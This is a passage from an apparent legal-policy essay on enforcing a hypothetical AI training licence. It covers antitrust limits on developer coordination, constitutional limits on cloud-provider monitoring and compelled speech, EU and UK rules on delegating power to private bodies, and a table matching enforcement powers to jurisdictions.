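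A licence could require every holder to waive these rights in advance, but the waiver might not be valid. Horse racing has a similar requirement, since owners and trainers must agree to the authority's rules and procedures before they can take part. FBT Gibbons reports that courts have allowed several challenges from individual doping cases to proceed, and that it is still unsettled whether such a waiver counts as knowing and voluntary. A developer that cannot legally train without signing has little choice, so its waiver may not count as voluntary.

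### When competitors cooperate

Developers that agree to train smaller models may be breaking antitrust law, even if they all sincerely fear a catastrophe. Agreements between competitors to restrict output are among the most legally risky, and injured customers can sue for three times their loss. Good intentions are a poor defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

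Official status does not always help either. North Carolina's dental board was a state agency, but six of its eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. When beauticians and shops began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged, the board sent them at least 47 letters ordering them to stop. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a board controlled by people active in the market it regulates has no immunity from antitrust law unless the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must examine the substance of a decision, have the power to veto or change it, and not compete in the market. The mere possibility of supervision is not enough. The Fifth Circuit's complaint about horse racing was similar, so real public review would help with both problems.

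A federal AI body could not use the dental board's defence, because that immunity protects the states. It would need an exemption from Congress, or would have to persuade a court that its statute cannot work alongside antitrust law. Courts rarely accept that argument. In 1963 the Supreme Court held the New York Stock Exchange liable for making its members cut their private telephone lines to a Texas broker without giving him notice, a reason or a hearing. The Court accepted that the exchange had to discipline people, but found that this did not require it to act in secret. Cloud companies that jointly refused to serve a developer would run a similar risk. They would be much safer if each separately followed a published order from the agency.

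Thomas wants the statute to include an antitrust exception for safety coordination. The voluntary agreement he proposes as a stopgap would rely on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that can shield such agreements from antitrust liability if the government asks for them. An exemption for the invented licence could be fairly narrow. Developers need one to design tests together, warn one another about break-ins by AI agents, and agree on a temporary pause that the agency has approved in writing, but not to obey a cap the agency has set, since obeying the law is not a conspiracy. The exemption should not cover prices, salaries, dividing up customers or a joint refusal to deal with a newcomer. Officials should attend the meetings and keep a record, because developers discussing how long to delay their next models could easily start discussing release dates.

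### Searches and compelled speech

Cloud companies would be the natural place to look for unlicensed training. The Fourth Amendment protects their customers against unreasonable government searches, but it does not restrict a company that searches customers' files for its own reasons. If the government requires the search, a court may treat the company as a government agent, and the Fourth Amendment would then apply.

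*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) compares the problem to that of child abuse images. Federal law requires online companies to report such images when they find them, but not to search for them. Appeal courts have therefore held that companies that choose to scan their customers' files are acting privately. The Commerce Department's draft rule of January 2024 would similarly have required a cloud company to report a foreign customer's large training run when it knew of one. A law that ordered cloud companies to search every customer's data for signs of dangerous training would be much more likely to make them government agents.

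The strength of a customer's privacy claim also depends on the type of information. The claim is weak for the customer's name, payment details, chip count and hours of use, which are business records that the cloud company already holds. It is stronger for model weights and training data, particularly if the customer has encrypted them. Lu argues that encryption supports a reasonable expectation of privacy, much as a locked briefcase does, though she notes that the legal scholar Orin Kerr disagrees and that courts have not settled the question for data in the cloud.

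If software flags a suspicious job and nobody at the cloud company has looked at the flagged material, an official who opens it may learn more than the company did, and so may need a warrant. Two appeal courts took that view in the child-abuse cases, and two others did not. A cloud company's alert should therefore contain only the figures that triggered it, which the agency can use to ask a judge for a warrant to see more.

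Most of these problems disappear for the licence holder if the licence lists exactly what inspectors may see. Lu notes that the value of a customer's consent depends on how clear and specific the terms are. A cloud contract that promises only "cooperation with regulators" might not be enough. The holder's consent also does not cover other customers in the same building, who have not applied for a licence and may be running, for example, a hospital's records system.

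Suppliers, not their customers, could object on free speech grounds. Requiring a supplier to report how many chips a customer used is probably lawful, because that is a routine fact, but requiring its opinion on whether the customer's model is dangerous is harder to justify. Lu argues that forcing a company to write decryption software would also be compelled speech under the First Amendment, since programmers express themselves in code. Apple made this argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted help unlocking a dead gunman's phone, but the FBI unlocked it without Apple and no appeal court ruled on the argument.

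That last step seems the weakest part of her case. Since 1994 American phone companies have had to build their networks so that police can carry out lawful wiretaps, which also means writing software they might prefer not to write. But they generally don't have to decrypt messages if the customer holds the key. A compute licence could similarly require suppliers to meter usage but leave inspection of a model's contents to an auditor working inside the developer's own systems.

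### European and British limits

The European Union's counterpart to the coal cases is a 1958 ruling by the Court of Justice. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidise imported scrap. An Italian company called Meroni challenged a demand for about 55 million lire, and the Court ruled in its favour. Under what is now known as the Meroni rule, a European institution may delegate only clearly defined executive tasks, whose performance it can check against objective criteria. It may not delegate wide discretion to make policy, or any power that it lacks itself, and the outside body must give reasons and face judicial review just as the institution would.

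Half a century later the EU had dozens of agencies, and a strict reading of Meroni threatened some of them. Britain, then a member, challenged the European Securities and Markets Authority's emergency power to ban certain bets on falling share prices. The Court upheld the power in 2014 because the law set detailed conditions for using it. It also stressed that the agency was a public body created by the EU's legislature, whereas Meroni had concerned private bodies. The ruling therefore gives little support to a private AI regulator. In 2024 the Court again drew on Meroni in a case about the failed Spanish bank Banco Popular, holding that an EU agency's rescue plan was binding only because the Commission had endorsed it.

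Under the AI Act, the Commission can appoint experts to evaluate a model but makes the decision itself, an arrangement that fits comfortably within the Meroni rule. A private body could probably also halt a training run automatically when a test score crossed a threshold fixed in the licence, because it would have no discretion over the halt. It could not decide how much risk Europe should accept. National law is more flexible, since Meroni limits only what EU institutions can delegate. For example, the private certifiers of medical devices can withdraw a certificate that a manufacturer needs to sell its product.

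Parliament can give a private company almost any power, because Britain has no written constitution to prevent it. The usual limits come from the Deregulation and Contracting Out Act 1994, which lets a minister authorise a contractor, by order, to carry out many official functions. The Act excludes making regulations, powers of entry, search and seizure, the judicial work of courts and tribunals, and anything that would necessarily affect an individual's liberty. A British AI agency could probably hire a firm to check test results under a suitable order, but allowing that firm to enter a developer's premises without permission would take a separate Act of Parliament. Human rights law would also entitle a developer facing a serious penalty to take its case to an independent tribunal.

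Private bodies can instead get some power by agreement. The Jockey Club, which then ran British racing, disqualified the Aga Khan's filly Aliysa after she won the 1989 Oaks and failed a drug test. When he asked for judicial review, the Court of Appeal refused because the club's power over him came from a contract. An AI standards body could discipline its members on the same basis, but it would have no power over a developer that didn't join.

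### Which powers fit which enforcer

No court has considered a training licence, so the entries below are inferences from these cases and statutes. "Alone" means the private body relies on a contract that the licence holder was free to refuse. "Supervised" means a statute grants the power and a public authority can overrule its use before serious harm occurs. "Doubtful" powers are best left to the public authority.

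| Power | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding records | Alone by contract; supervised if compulsory | Alone by contract; supervised if compulsory | Alone by contract; supervised if compulsory |
| Entering premises without notice | Supervised at the named sites; doubtful elsewhere without a warrant | Supervised at the named sites; doubtful elsewhere | Alone with the owner's permission; otherwise doubtful without a new Act |
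| Questioning staff | Alone if they agree; supervised if compulsory | Alone if they agree; supervised if compulsory | Alone if they agree; doubtful if compulsory |
| Ordering an interim halt | Doubtful unless an official approves it first | Supervised if a fixed number triggers it; doubtful if it needs judgment | Supervised, with a quick appeal |
| Fining | Supervised for small fines; doubtful for large ones, which may need a jury | Doubtful | Doubtful without a new Act |
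| Suspending the licence | Supervised, with agency review first | Doubtful | Supervised, with an appeal to a tribunal |
| Revoking the licence | Doubtful unless the agency makes the final decision | Doubtful | Doubtful without a new Act |
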